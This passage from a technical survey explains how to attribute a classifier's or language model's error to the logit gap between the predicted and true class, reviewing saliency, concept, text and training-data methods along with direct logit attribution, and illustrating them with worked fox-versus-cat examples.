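In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) gave a picture of a 3 to a network that classifies handwritten digits. They made maps for several digits by multiplying each pixel by the gradient of that digit's logit. The 3 was clearly visible in every map, partly because of the multiplication. A pixel with a value of zero gets no credit for any digit, while a pixel on a pen stroke usually gets some for all of them, so much of each map is a copy of the image.

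Grad-CAM has a similar problem, because it builds the maps for all classes from the same grids and changes only the weights. The grids that respond to fur have high weights for both fox and cat, so fur dominates both maps.

*CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) measures how much the maps for a network's two most probable classes overlap. It takes the top 5% of pixels in each map and counts how many appear in both. Two random selections would share about 5% of their pixels, but the paper sets a far more lenient standard, under which a method passes if its median overlap is significantly below 50%.

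With networks trained on ImageNet, Grad-CAM passed on a DenseNet but failed on a ResNet, a VGG and a ConvNeXt. The p-value was 1 on the ResNet and the VGG, which in this one-sided test means that the overlap was mostly above 50%. On the DenseNet, Grad-CAM passed with the final convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 grids were active for a typical class, but failed when Williamson and colleagues used a later layer in which nearly all the grids were active.

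The overlap was measured only on images that the networks classified correctly, so it is unknown for misclassified images. It is probably at least as large for those, because a network tends to confuse classes that share features.

Their own method, also called CASE, takes the gradient of the predicted class and removes its component along the average gradient of a few easily confused classes. This resembles subtracting the cat's gradient from the fox's, but the amount subtracted differs. Suppose fur and muzzle each raise the fox logit at a rate of 1, and fur and stripes do the same for the cat logit.

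| Feature | Gradient of the fox logit | Gradient of the cat logit | Gradient of the gap | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Muzzle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stripes | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |

CASE subtracts only half of the cat's gradient here, because that is enough to make the remainder perpendicular to the cat's gradient. Half of the fur's weight stays in the explanation, and the stripes get half the weight they have in the gap. CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks, but its map doesn't divide the gap among image regions.

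Williamson and colleagues also masked the pixels that each method ranked highest and measured how far the confidence fell. On the ResNet, it fell by 14.1 percentage points with CASE and 13.6 with Grad-CAM, not a significant difference. On the VGG, one of the other methods caused a significantly smaller drop than CASE and two caused significantly larger ones. CASE could still be finding the distinguishing features despite those larger drops, because masking the fur can also lower the model's confidence in the fox class by weakening the evidence for a fox over the hundreds of other classes.

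### Letting classes compete for pixels

Instead of subtracting maps, one can compare each pixel's scores across all the class maps, as Gupta and Arora proposed in 2019. A positive score stays in the fox map only if it is higher than the pixel's score for every other class, and a negative score stays only if it is lower than all the others. All other scores in the map become zero.

In ReLU networks without biases, the scores in each map add up to that class's logit, so the votes are comparable across classes. Gupta and Arora found that in an ordinary network with biases, the sum is approximately proportional to the logit.

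If we treat the three regions of the cat photograph as pixels and leave out the dog class, fox scores higher than cat on the head and the background but lower on the flank. The fox map therefore shows 6.2 for the head, 2.5 for the background and zero for the flank. This removes the flank's fur score, but also the evidence that the flank favored cat. The head's fur score remains, because the class with the higher score in a region keeps its whole score, however small the margin.

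Walter, Vreeken and Fischer replaced this all-or-nothing rule with a softmax. Their first version, *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps* (2025), describes three steps:

1. Choose a set of classes and make a map for each with any gradient-based method.
2. At each pixel, apply a softmax with a temperature of 0.1 to the pixel's values in the different maps, which gives each class a share of the pixel.
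3. Multiply each class's map by its shares, and set a pixel to zero unless the class's share exceeds an equal split by at least 0.01.

Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.8 in the fox map and 0.6 in the cat map. Dividing the difference of 0.2 by a temperature of 0.1 gives a gap of 2, so softmax assigns 88% of the pixel to the fox and 12% to the cat. The pixel's new value is 0.8 × 0.88, or 0.70, in the fox map and zero in the cat map. If both values are 0.8, each class gets half, and the pixel is removed from both maps.

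The result depends heavily on which classes are compared. Suppose we add a teapot class whose map has a value of 0 at that last pixel. Fox and cat still get about half each, but this is now more than an equal share, which is one third for three classes, so the pixel stays in both maps. Walter and colleagues intend this, since they want to show features that a few related classes share. For the misread cat, however, adding the teapot would bring the fur back into both maps. One of their standard settings compares the most probable classes with the least probable one, and another compares only the most and least probable classes. Someone investigating an error should instead compare just the predicted class and the true class.

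#### How well class competition works

Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025) presented the later version, titled *Hidden in Plain Sight -- Class Competition Focuses Attribution Maps*, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They attribute unspecific heatmaps mainly to using a single logit as the target. They report that comparing classes improved 18 attribution methods on 7 network architectures by up to a factor of two, but the typical gain was smaller.

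One test was the grid-pointing game. The researchers joined four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and made a map for each class. They measured what share of each map lay on the photograph of its class. A map spread evenly over the grid would score 25%. The first version of the work used 12,500 grids and five attribution methods. These are the results for three of them.

| Method | ResNet-50, alone | ResNet-50, with competition | Vision transformer, alone | Vision transformer, with competition |
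|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72% | 91% | 40% | 43% |
| Guided backpropagation | 35% | 89% | 27% | 54% |
| Integrated gradients | 42% | 58% | 36% | 50% |

Guided backpropagation gained the most from competition. This variant of the plain gradient discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, and its maps hardly depend on the class. For a picture of a drinking vessel, it produced nearly identical maps for coffee mug and beer glass. With competition, the mug map emphasized the handle and the beer glass map the shape of the cup.

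The grid is easier than explaining most errors because each class has its own part of the image and the researchers know in advance which classes to compare. In ordinary photographs from MS-COCO, the share of the map that fell on the right object rose by an average of only 4 percentage points for the ResNet-50; for Grad-CAM, it rose from 15% to 18%.

Another test replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backward, and checked whether the maps changed. They should change, because randomizing the weights removes what the network learned. With competition, the maps changed more for all five methods. Gupta and Arora's analysis suggests that part of this improvement is automatic. If the scores are random, each of the k classes wins a given pixel with probability 1/k, so the map for any one class is nearly blank. Passing this test therefore doesn't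 show that a trained network's map is correct.

Walter and colleagues also started from a blurred image, restored the pixels that each map ranked highest, and measured how soon the prediction returned. Competition made little difference for the ResNet-50 (Grad-CAM's score rose from 0.73 to 0.74) and lowered several scores for the transformer. Walter and colleagues suggest that maps score higher on this test when they highlight the whole object, whereas their own maps pick out the distinguishing parts.

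One of their examples is more relevant to explaining errors. A network was certain that a picture showed a zebra rather than a bison. Guided backpropagation marked some regions as evidence for bison, but blanking them out reduced the probability of zebra from 1.00 to 0.00, so those regions had included the evidence for zebra. With competition between the maps, blanking out the bison regions left the probability of zebra at 0.97. This is only one picture, but a map that separates the evidence for two classes should produce this result.

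Competition has one disadvantage for explaining an error: unlike the values from subtraction, its values don't add up to the logit gap. The pixel that favored fox over cat by 0.2 appears in the fox map as 0.70. The map can show where the fox's evidence lies, but not how much each region added to the gap.

### From regions to concepts

A map that highlights the cat's head doesn't show whether the network responded to the shape of the muzzle, its color or something else in the same place. Concept methods address this by dividing the target among patterns that recur in many images. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) applies this idea to logit gaps.

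They first collect a network's activations for many images or image crops of one class. Each set of activations is a list of numbers, none of them negative. Non-negative matrix factorization, or NMF, then looks for a small number of patterns, ten in their experiments, whose weighted sums come as close as possible to the original lists:

a ≈ u_1 · w_1 + u_2 · w_2 + … + u_10 · w_10

Here a is the list of activations for one image, each w is a concept, meaning a pattern that all the images share, and each u is the amount of that concept in this image. Neither the patterns nor the amounts can be negative, so one concept can't cancel another, which tends to produce patterns that resemble parts of objects. The method doesn't name its concepts, so a person has to work out what each one represents by looking at the crops that contain the most of it.

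For a new image, the method keeps the concepts fixed and finds the amounts of each that together best fit the image's activations. It then rebuilds the activations from those amounts, feeds them through the rest of the network and subtracts one class's logit from the other's, so the logit gap becomes a function of the ten amounts. Applying integrated gradients to that function, starting from zero for every concept, gives each concept a positive or negative share of the gap.

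If the activations feed directly into the network's last linear layer, the gradient is constant along the path, so the calculation reduces to a multiplication. Suppose the photograph contains 2 units of a pointed-muzzle concept, and each unit raises the fox logit by 2.1 and lowers the cat logit by 0.25. The concept then contributes 2 × (2.1 + 0.25) = 4.7 to the gap.

Each share has two parts: the concept's effect on the predicted class's logit, and its effect on the other class's logit with the sign reversed. Visser and colleagues call the first part target support and the second foil suppression, where the foil is the class used for contrast. If the features in the running example were concepts, their shares would split like this.

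| Concept | Support for fox | Suppression of cat | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | +8.0 | −8.0 | 0 |
| Stripes | −1.0 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Pointed muzzle | +4.2 | +0.5 | +4.7 |
| Snowy background | +2.5 | −1.0 | +1.5 |

Fur is entirely shared evidence and the snow is partly shared, while the muzzle raises one logit and slightly lowers the other.

#### Beagles and foxhounds

Visser and colleagues tried the method on a ResNet-50 that often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. They extracted ten concepts from beagle images and compared each concept's ordinary importance for the beagle class with its share of the logit gap between the two breeds.

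The rankings differed. Concept 9 was important for recognizing beagles in general but contributed much less to telling them from foxhounds. Concept 2 came from pictures of beagles, but its share was strongly negative, so it favored foxhound over beagle. Someone looking only at its importance for beagle could easily have mistaken it for evidence of a beagle.

Several of the main concepts had large effects on both the beagle and foxhound logits, and these effects partly cancelled in the gap. When the researchers compared beagle with Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed that the network confuses with it less often, more concepts raised the beagle logit and hardly affected the ridgeback logit. They suggest that the network confuses beagles and foxhounds because it has fewer concepts that distinguish them. This explanation fits the results, but two pairs of breeds are not enough to establish it.

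#### Removing concepts

To check whether the shares reflect the network's behavior, Visser and colleagues removed concepts and measured how the gap changed. One way is to set a concept's amount to zero and rebuild the activations from the rest. The other works on the original activations, subtracting the part that lies along the concept's direction:

a_new = a − (a · ŵ) · ŵ

where ŵ is the concept's pattern scaled to a length of 1.

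They used the second way on 202 pairs of classes, each time removing the two concepts with the largest shares in one direction. This moved the gap in the predicted direction more than removing random concepts did. The advantage over ranking concepts by ordinary class importance was less clear-cut, and it was clearest for concepts with negative shares, which favor the other class. This makes sense because a concept that strongly favors beagle over foxhound is usually also important for beagle, so both rankings find it, but ordinary importance isn't designed to find evidence against the class.

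The main weakness is that the concepts reproduce the activations only approximately, so Visser and colleagues warn against relying on the exact size of a share. They found, though, that the order and signs of the shares held up in both the rebuilt and the original activations. For a single error, it is easy to compare the rebuilt gap with the real one. If the concepts give fox a lead of 1.4 instead of 2.2, they leave 0.8 unexplained. If they put cat ahead, they haven't reproduced the error, so their shares can't explain it.

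The choice of images also matters. Visser and colleagues took concepts only from the class they were explaining in each pair. For the cat misclassified as a fox, concepts taken only from images that the model classifies as foxes might not include stripes, and the reconstruction would then lose the best evidence for cat. Their definition also allows concepts from the other class or from both, which seems safer for explaining an error, but their experiments didn't test this.

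### A contrast that revealed a bias

*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (Herdt and Otero Baguer, 2025) compares Alaskan malamutes with Siberian huskies, two similar breeds of sled dog, using a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. The paper first extracts six concepts for each breed separately and shows each concept as a set of image crops. The crops for both breeds are mostly of noses, eyes, ears and fur, and they look so similar that nobody could tell from them why the network chose one breed over the other.

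The explanation for malamute also failed a simple test. When Herdt and Otero Baguer joined the crops for the six malamute concepts into one image, the network gave malamute a probability of only 0.14 and Eskimo dog, a third breed, 0.37.

They then looked for concepts that separate the two breeds by training a small linear classifier, instead of using the logit gap, to distinguish activations that supported malamute from those that supported husky. They weighted each activation by how far it lay on the malamute side, then applied NMF as before. An image made from the new crops received a probability of 0.50 for malamute. Three of the six concepts had not appeared in the earlier explanation: dog feet on grass, grass alone, and what looked like the tops of human heads.

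Grass and nearby people are not features of a malamute, so this suggested that the network was relying on the surroundings. To test this, Herdt and Otero Baguer pasted a person into the corner of 60 images that the network had classified as huskies.

| Image | Average probability of husky | Average probability of malamute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.377 | 0.203 | 1.86 |
| Person added | 0.265 | 0.265 | 1.00 |
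| Black patch of the same shape | 0.342 | 0.189 | 1.81 |

The black patch lowered both probabilities but left their ratio, which depends only on the gap between the two breeds' logits, almost unchanged. Covering part of the picture therefore can't account for the effect of the person. The result is still fairly narrow, because the cut-out of the person came from a photograph that the network had classified as a malamute and may have carried other cues, and there was no similar test for grass.

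How often the method would work is also uncertain. Herdt and Otero Baguer tested their linear classifiers by shifting an image's activations from one class towards another chosen at random. This changed the prediction to the new class in about 80% of pairs with the network from the dog example, but in only 34% with an ordinary ResNet-50.

They selected images by the network's predictions, not the true labels, reasoning that leaving out misclassified images could hide what causes the failures. The same approach is useful for explaining an error, because the images the model classifies as foxes include the cats in snow, which a set of real fox images would leave out.

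### Explanations in words

With crops, a person still has to guess what a concept means. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) describes FaithTrace, which ranks short phrases by their effect on a class's logit.

FaithTrace learns a linear conversion from the classifier's features to the features of CLIP, the model that compares images with text. Two other models generate phrases that might describe the class or the image. For each phrase, FaithTrace finds the small change to the classifier's features that would raise CLIP's score for how well the image matches the phrase. It then calculates how fast the class's logit rises as the features change in that direction and reports the phrases with the highest rates.

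For a picture of a brambling, a small finch, two earlier methods produced phrases such as "feeding on ground" and "birdseed", which fit many birds. FaithTrace produced "orange mottled plumage". On a ResNet-50, the direction of FaithTrace's top phrase lowered the logit in 3.6% of cases, compared with 25.4% for the better of the two earlier methods. FaithTrace chooses its phrases using almost the same measure, so the good result was to be expected.

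Because the method scores phrases against a single logit, it can return evidence shared by both classes when the model has made a mistake. For example, "thick fur" might rank equally high for fox and cat. The remedy is to calculate each phrase's rate for both classes and subtract one from the other.

| Phrase | Rate for fox | Rate for cat | Rate for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick fur | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
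| Pointed muzzle | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Striped coat | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.5 |

These numbers are invented, but the subtraction is exact, because the rate of change of a difference is the difference between the rates. The candidate phrases must describe both animals, since a list written only for foxes wouldn't include a striped coat.

Yamauchi and colleagues partly make such a contrast when they evaluate phrases. In one test, they change the features by larger amounts and measure the class's lead over its strongest rival instead of its logit alone. But the strongest rival can change from step to step, so when explaining an error it would be clearer to always use the true class as the rival.

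The rates also leave out how much of a feature the image contains. They predict what would happen if the image became slightly more like the phrase. "Wearing a collar" might have a high rate for cat even though the animal in the photograph has no collar. Using phrases that one of the models generates from the image reduces this risk, but that model can describe things that aren't there. A concept's share of the gap avoids the problem because it multiplies the rate by the amount of the concept present.

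### Choosing the contrast class

The natural way to explain an error is to contrast the predicted class with the true class. Choosing a contrast is harder when a third class is also close. Suppose again that the dog's logit is 13.9, between the fox's 14.2 and the cat's 12.0. Explaining why the model predicted fox rather than dog means attributing a gap of 0.3, while explaining why it predicted fox rather than cat means attributing a gap of 2.2.

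These questions are related because the gaps add up. The fox leads the dog by 0.3 and the dog leads the cat by 1.9, so the fox leads the cat by 2.2. Each feature's contributions add up in the same way. If the snow adds 0.2 to the fox's lead over the dog and 1.3 to the dog's lead over the cat, it adds 1.5 to the fox's lead over the cat. Its main effect would then be to raise both the fox and the dog relative to the cat. With three classes, any two gaps determine the third, so explaining two pairs is enough.

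Williamson and colleagues use a table of a network's past confusions to contrast the predicted class with the classes the network most often confuses with it. This is a sensible way to study how a model recognizes foxes in general, but for a particular photograph it may select a class with a very low logit, and it may leave out the true class. Contrasting fox with the least probable class would be even less useful for explaining an error, since almost everything about an animal distinguishes it from, say, a teapot.

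Sometimes the right answer covers several classes. ImageNet has separate classes for different kinds of cat, and someone may want to know why the model chose fox instead of any cat. Visser and colleagues combine the logits of a group by taking the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials:

z_group = log(Σ_k exp(z_k))

The log-sum-exp of a group's logits is the natural group score under softmax, because the gap between two such scores equals the log-odds of one group against the other. If tabby has a logit of 12.0 and tiger cat has 11.5, their group score is 12.47, and the fox's lead falls from 2.2 over tabby alone to about 1.7 over cats in general. The gradient of the group score is a weighted average of the two classes' gradients (62% tabby, 38% tiger cat), so any gradient-based method can explain the new gap.

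*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) describes a different way to handle groups of classes. Its model, CALM, calculates the joint probability of each class and each location of the cue that identified it. Because these are probabilities, one can add the maps for all the dog breeds in ImageNet to show where the evidence for a dog lies, which isn't possible with ordinary heatmaps that were scaled separately. However, the method requires a classifier built in this way.

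The contrast can also be with a group of images. *DiffCAM* (Li, 2025) looks for the direction in which an example differs most clearly from a reference group. Comparing the misread photograph with correctly classified photographs of cats could show what is unusual about it, such as the snow behind the cat. An unusual feature may not have affected the decision, so we still need to check whether it contributed to the gap.

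### Showing what both classes share

In their first version, Walter and colleagues object that methods based on contrast alone lose the features that classes share, even though the network uses them. For example, fur is part of why the model didn't answer "teapot", but an explanation of the gap between fox and cat leaves it out.

The objection is correct, and reporting the two logits next to the gap addresses it. A concept explanation already does this with its separate columns for support and suppression. A heatmap explanation needs three maps on the same scale, one each for fox, cat and the difference.

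One should subtract the average logit over all classes before comparing the two logits across photographs, because this removes the arbitrary constant that Oh and Noh warn about. The resulting maps still highlight most of the fur. That was a drawback for explaining why fox scored higher than cat, but it helps show what the two classes have in common.

Suppose two misclassified photographs have the same gap.

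| Photograph | Fox, above average | Cat, above average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat in clear view | 12.2 | 10.0 | 2.2 |
| Cat mostly hidden by snow | 3.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

The model detected strong evidence for both animals in the first photograph but weighted it wrongly, while in the second it detected little evidence for either. The map of the gap could be identical in the two cases, with the background favoring fox by the same amount. The other two maps would be bright over the animal's coat in the first photograph and nearly blank there in the second. The first error is a reason to examine how the model distinguishes foxes from cats, while a better view of the animal might have prevented the second.

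## Tracing the error to layers and training examples

Suppose a model detects strong evidence for both animals but predicts fox. Tracing the error can show where in the network the evidence for fox began to outweigh the evidence for the other animal, or which training images led the network to weigh the evidence that way. Heatmaps and concept lists don't provide this information, because a heatmap attributes the prediction to pixels or to one late layer, a concept list usually describes a single layer, and neither explains how the network learned its weights.

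### Following concepts from layer to layer

Kim and colleagues studied the tiger cat that a network took for a boxer by drawing an interlayer concept graph. Each node is a concept in one layer, and each edge measures how much that concept contributed to a concept in a later layer. They build the graph in three steps:

1. Find each layer's concepts. They collect 50,000 lists of activations per layer, each from one position in one image, and sort similar lists into clusters. The average of each cluster serves as a concept, so clustering takes the place of matrix factorization.
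2. Describe the image. They rebuild the activations at each position as a weighted sum of a few concepts, and keep the concepts that contribute most to a class's logit.
3. Connect the layers. They feed one layer's rebuilt activations through the part of the network that leads to a later layer, and measure how closely the result points in the direction of a concept there. Integrated gradients divides this alignment score among the earlier layer's concepts, and each share becomes an edge.

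They chose integrated gradients after comparing several attribution methods on 100 ImageNet images. They deleted the earlier layer's concepts one by one, from most to least important according to each method, and the alignment fell fastest with integrated gradients. When they added concepts back in the same order, the alignment sometimes rose above its original value, because the concepts still missing were ones that worked against the later concept.

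In the graph of the misclassified tiger cat, the lower half of the image activated concepts that Kim and colleagues labeled "striped feline face", "striped feline legs" and "striped cat face". These led to higher concepts for tiger cat and tiger, which share a striped-feline concept and differ only in how strongly it contributes to each. The upper half activated boxer concepts, which led to the rival boxer class.

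A heatmap of the gap could have shown that the two halves had opposite effects on it. The graph also shows that the evidence for tiger cat formed normally across the layers, through concepts that real tiger cats also activate. Someone repairing this network would therefore look at the boxer route first.

The graph has several limits as an explanation of the error. Kim and colleagues don't give the image's logits or probabilities, so we can't tell whether the logit gap was small. Their edges are attributions, and they claim only a systematic way to generate plausible explanations, not "formal causal identification". The edges also measure alignment between concepts, so adding them up along a route doesn't give the boxer's share of the logit gap. Selecting concepts by their contribution to the gap, rather than to one class's logit, would at least keep evidence shared by both classes from crowding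 the graph.

The graph also omits the part of the activations that the concepts don't reconstruct. In the eight layers that Kim and colleagues checked, this missing part was between 37% and 69% as long as the original activation vector. The two other concept-finding methods they tried did worse in most layers.

A second case shows more clearly what the layers add. A small, deliberate change to the pixels made a network label a border collie as a sea slug. The lower-layer concepts that led to this answer were ordinary, such as white fur, a rounded black-and-white ear and a wrinkle-like shape. The mistake appeared in a higher layer, which combined them into a concept for the wrinkles of a sea slug. The paper gives the two classes' final logits as 0.00084 and 0.310, which would be almost a tie. However, these values are probably probabilities, which would imply a logit gap of 5.9.

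The concepts have to be found only once per network, but there are many of them. Kim and colleagues use eight per channel, which comes to 16,384 in the last layers of a ResNet-50. Each pair of layers then needs its own round of integrated gradients, and a person has to look at example regions to name the concepts.

### Finding the training images behind an error

A graph of concepts can show that snow raised the fox logit, but not why the network learned to associate snow with foxes. Perhaps many of the training photographs of foxes contained snow. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, describe a way to check that first finds the training images most closely related to the error and then marks the regions of those images that matter.

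The first part compares gradients. For any labeled image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a list with one number per weight, and training lowers the loss by moving the weights in the opposite direction. If two images have similar gradients, a training step on one also lowers the loss on the other. If their gradients point in opposite directions, the step raises it. The score is the cosine similarity of the two gradients:

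score = (g_train · g_test) / (|g_train| · |g_test|)

It ranges from −1 for the most harmful training images to 1 for the most helpful.

Leaving out the biases, the last layer's gradient for class k's weights is the image's features multiplied by an error. This error is the probability of class k, minus 1 if k is the labeled class. For the misread cat, the errors are +0.887 for fox, −0.902 for cat and +0.015 for dog. The score for this layer is therefore the cosine similarity of the two images' errors times the cosine similarity of their features.

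Suppose three training photographs are each labeled fox or cat. The model gives each photograph's correct label a probability of 80%, the other of those two labels 15%, and dog 5%. The feature similarities below are invented.

| Training photograph | Similarity of the errors | Similarity of the features | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox in snow | −0.97 | 0.7 | −0.68 |
| Fox in a forest | −0.97 | 0.2 | −0.19 |
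| Cat in snow | 0.97 | 0.7 | 0.68 |

The most harmful images are those that look like the misread photograph to the network but have the wrong class as their label.

The cosine similarity score ignores the length of the gradients, so the fox in snow would score about the same if the model gave its label a probability of 99.9%, even though another training step on that image would then hardly change the weights. The score also uses the finished network, so it describes the effect of further training and only suggests what earlier training did.

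Influence functions, an older alternative, estimate how the result would change if an image had counted for more during training. They require inverting a very large matrix of second derivatives. Bacha and George found that they often returned odd or poorly fitted images with no visible connection to the test image.

In the second part, Bacha and George attribute the score to individual pixels of the training image. They calculate how fast the score changes with each pixel, and average the result over 50 noisy copies of the image to get a cleaner map.

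#### A sheep taken for a dog

Bacha and George fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, using Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs of 20 kinds of object. The model classified a sheep as a dog. One of the two most harmful training images showed a dalmatian, which resembled the sheep. The other showed a dog and a sheep together, and the map highlighted the dog.

This explanation is plausible, but Bacha and George did not remove the two images and retrain the network to test whether it would then classify the sheep correctly. ImageNet also contains more than a hundred dog breeds, so the network may have learned to classify pale, woolly animals as dogs before it was trained on any of the images they searched.

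Their numbers come from a different experiment, with a small network and CIFAR-10. For each of 50 test images, they picked the 20 most helpful images from a set the network had not trained on. They kept some of the pixels in each, replaced the rest with the dataset average, and took one more training step on the result. If the map is right, keeping the pixels it ranks highest should lower the loss on the test image more than keeping random ones.

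| Pixels kept | Change in loss, pixels chosen by the map | Change in loss, random pixels | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 | −0.073 (−0.116 to −0.030) |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 | −0.161 (−0.215 to −0.108) |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 | −0.058 (−0.100 to −0.015) |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 | −0.021 (−0.057 to +0.016) |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 |

The map clearly outperformed random selection up to about 60% of the pixels. The intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the 1,000 pairs as independent, although each test image appears in 20 of them. The experiment also used only helpful images, whereas explaining an error requires maps of harmful ones. Taking one extra step is also a much weaker test than retraining the network without the suspect images.

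#### Evidence that is missing from the photograph

The strongest argument for looking at the training data is that the cause of an error may not be in the test image. Bacha and George, for example, put a red square in the corner of every training image of a sheep and trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows. The network came to rely on the square, so it often misclassified sheep without one as cows.

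Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep in one of these misclassified photographs, which did not show what had gone wrong. The training images with the highest scores were sheep with red squares, and the maps of those images highlighted the square. Attributing the prediction to pixels in the test image could not have revealed this. The cat photograph could have a similar problem if, say, nearly every cat in the training set had been indoors.

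In a further experiment with CIFAR-10, Bacha and George varied the share of dog images with a colored square from none to all in 17 steps. As the share rose, the network labeled more ships with a square as dogs, and more of the top-ranked pixels in the harmful training images fell inside the square. So the method finds a planted cause more clearly when the network depends on it more. Natural causes, such as snow, are more spread out and vary from picture to picture.

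The search needs one gradient per training image, and for a ResNet-18 each gradient has about 11 million numbers. It also needs the weights and the training data, which rules it out for most commercial models.

### A language model's next token is also a class

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and applies softmax. A wrong token is thus a misclassification among many thousands of classes, and the gap between its logit and the right token's can be interpreted in the same way as the gap between the fox and cat logits.

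Most language models are transformers, in which every layer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it. The total starts as the embedding, a list of numbers that represents the latest token. Each layer then adds the output of an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and of an MLP, a small network that works on each position separately:

h = embedding + attention_1 + MLP_1 + attention_2 + MLP_2 + …

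A token's logit is the product of h and that token's output vector, just as the logit of fox is the product of the features and the weights for fox. Since h is a sum, the logit is too. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) gives the formula for this calculation, called direct logit attribution, and also splits each attention layer's share by the part of the prompt it came from.

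To explain an error, one multiplies each component's output by the difference between the two tokens' output vectors:

contribution of c to the gap = (r_wrong − r_right) · c

Here c is the output of one component and each r is a token's output vector. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for models that score answers, also presents direct logit attribution as a comparison of two tokens' logits. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) attributes one logit at a time, and lists as a limitation that its method misses components that suppress an answer.

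#### What the final normalization does

The model normalizes h before computing the logits, partly by dividing it by a measure of its overall size. Suppose a two-layer model wrongly gives "fox" a logit 2.2 higher than "cat", and the divisor for this prompt is 5.

| Component | Contribution before normalization | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Attention, layer 1 | +6.0 | +1.2 |
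| MLP, layer 1 | +9.0 | +1.8 |
| Attention, layer 2 | −7.5 | −1.5 |
| MLP, layer 2 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | +11.0 | +2.2 |

The simplest form of the formula ignores the normalization and gives a total of 11.0 instead of 2.2. The usual remedy is to hold the divisor at its value for this prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this at every layer of a model, and the result is linear only around that input. With the divisor fixed, the contributions add up to the gap, so one can check the calculation by comparing their total with the model's real output, as *reward-lens* does in its tests.

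The sum is exact, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing a component. Removing the first layer's MLP would leave a gap of 2.0 before normalization, or 0.4 after dividing by 5. But removing it would also change the size of h, and so the divisor. If the divisor fell to 4, the gap would be 0.5.

A larger problem is that the attribution is direct, so each component gets credit only for what it adds to the total itself. The attention part of layer 1 might have found the word "snow" in the prompt, and the MLP of layer 2 might have turned it into evidence for "fox", but the MLP would get all the credit. The method needs only one ordinary run of the model with its intermediate outputs saved, but finding out what the MLP's output depended on requires a graph of how the components affect one another.

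### A wrong token followed through the layers

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces real errors on four standard tests of language models. In one case, a prompt asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, to repeat the request word for word and then give two names for a new tonic, each in double angle brackets.

The model repeated the request correctly, but then wrote "First" instead of the "<<" that should have opened the first name. "First" came right after the request in the prompt, so the model had apparently kept copying. The logit for "First" was 5.25 higher than the logit for "<<", which made "First" about 190 times as probable.

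Tan and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to trace this gap back to the prompt. The method divides the gap among the model's states in the last layer, then divides each share among the states in the layer before, and so on down to the prompt. A heatmap of the prompt showed strong evidence for the error from the token "First" and strong evidence against it from "<<" and "brackets". It did not show why "First" outweighed the other two by so much.

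The graph of the layers gave more detail:

| Layer | What happened |
|---|---|
| Up to 15 | The evidence for the two tokens grew at similar rates |
| 16 | The evidence for "<<" jumped from 6.72 to 14.0 and overtook "First", with the help of earlier tokens such as "brackets such as" |
| 18, 20 and 23 | "First" made large additions at the final position |
| 22 and 24 | "<<" made large additions there, but smaller in total |

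The model had therefore registered the instruction about brackets, and for a while the evidence for "<<" was stronger than the evidence for "First". In the later layers, the copying kept adding evidence for "First", which overtook "<<". A model that never registers the instruction has a different problem, and Tan and colleagues found an example of that too. The same model wrote a comma after being told not to use any, and the word "commas" in its prompt hardly counted against the error. In the larger Qwen3-4B, the word clearly counted against it.

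The 14.0 is not a share of the 5.25, because the version of the method that produced it gives up the requirement that each layer's shares add up to the same total, in exchange for more faithful rankings. Each node is the model's whole state at one token in one layer, so the graph shows where evidence passed but not what it represented.

#### How many errors can be traced this way

The main difficulty is finding the two tokens to compare. Tan and colleagues took the first token at which an answer went wrong. They used four language models to identify it, and people checked the cases in which at least two models identified the same one. Replacing that token with the alternative had to correct the answer, and the logit gap between the two had to be larger than 1. Only 17% to 21% of the failures on three of the tests met these conditions, compared with 41% of the failures in mathematics.

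In most cases that passed those three tests, the heatmap of the prompt alone showed a pattern. Most often, the model had given too little weight to a relevant word. In mathematics, many errors remained unexplained even with the graph. For instance, after working out that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, the model wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1. The fault presumably lay in the calculation, and a graph of whole states can't show the calculation's steps.

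People identified the reported patterns by reading the heatmaps and graphs, with a second person checking, and it is easy to find a reason for an error after the fact. In the same study, masking about two of the highest-ranked tokens was enough on average to change the answer, which gives the patterns some independent support.

They also used saved versions of another model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, to look for the stage of training that corrected such errors. The gaps shrank mostly during supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers, and much of the change in attribution came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. This narrows the search to a small part of the data with little effort, though it doesn't identify any particular training example.

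Computing the graphs takes fairly little compute and no extra training. On one A100 graphics processor, the backward passes for a prompt of about 1,500 tokens took 2.4 seconds with the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 13.3 seconds with an 8-billion-parameter one.

### Graphs of individual features

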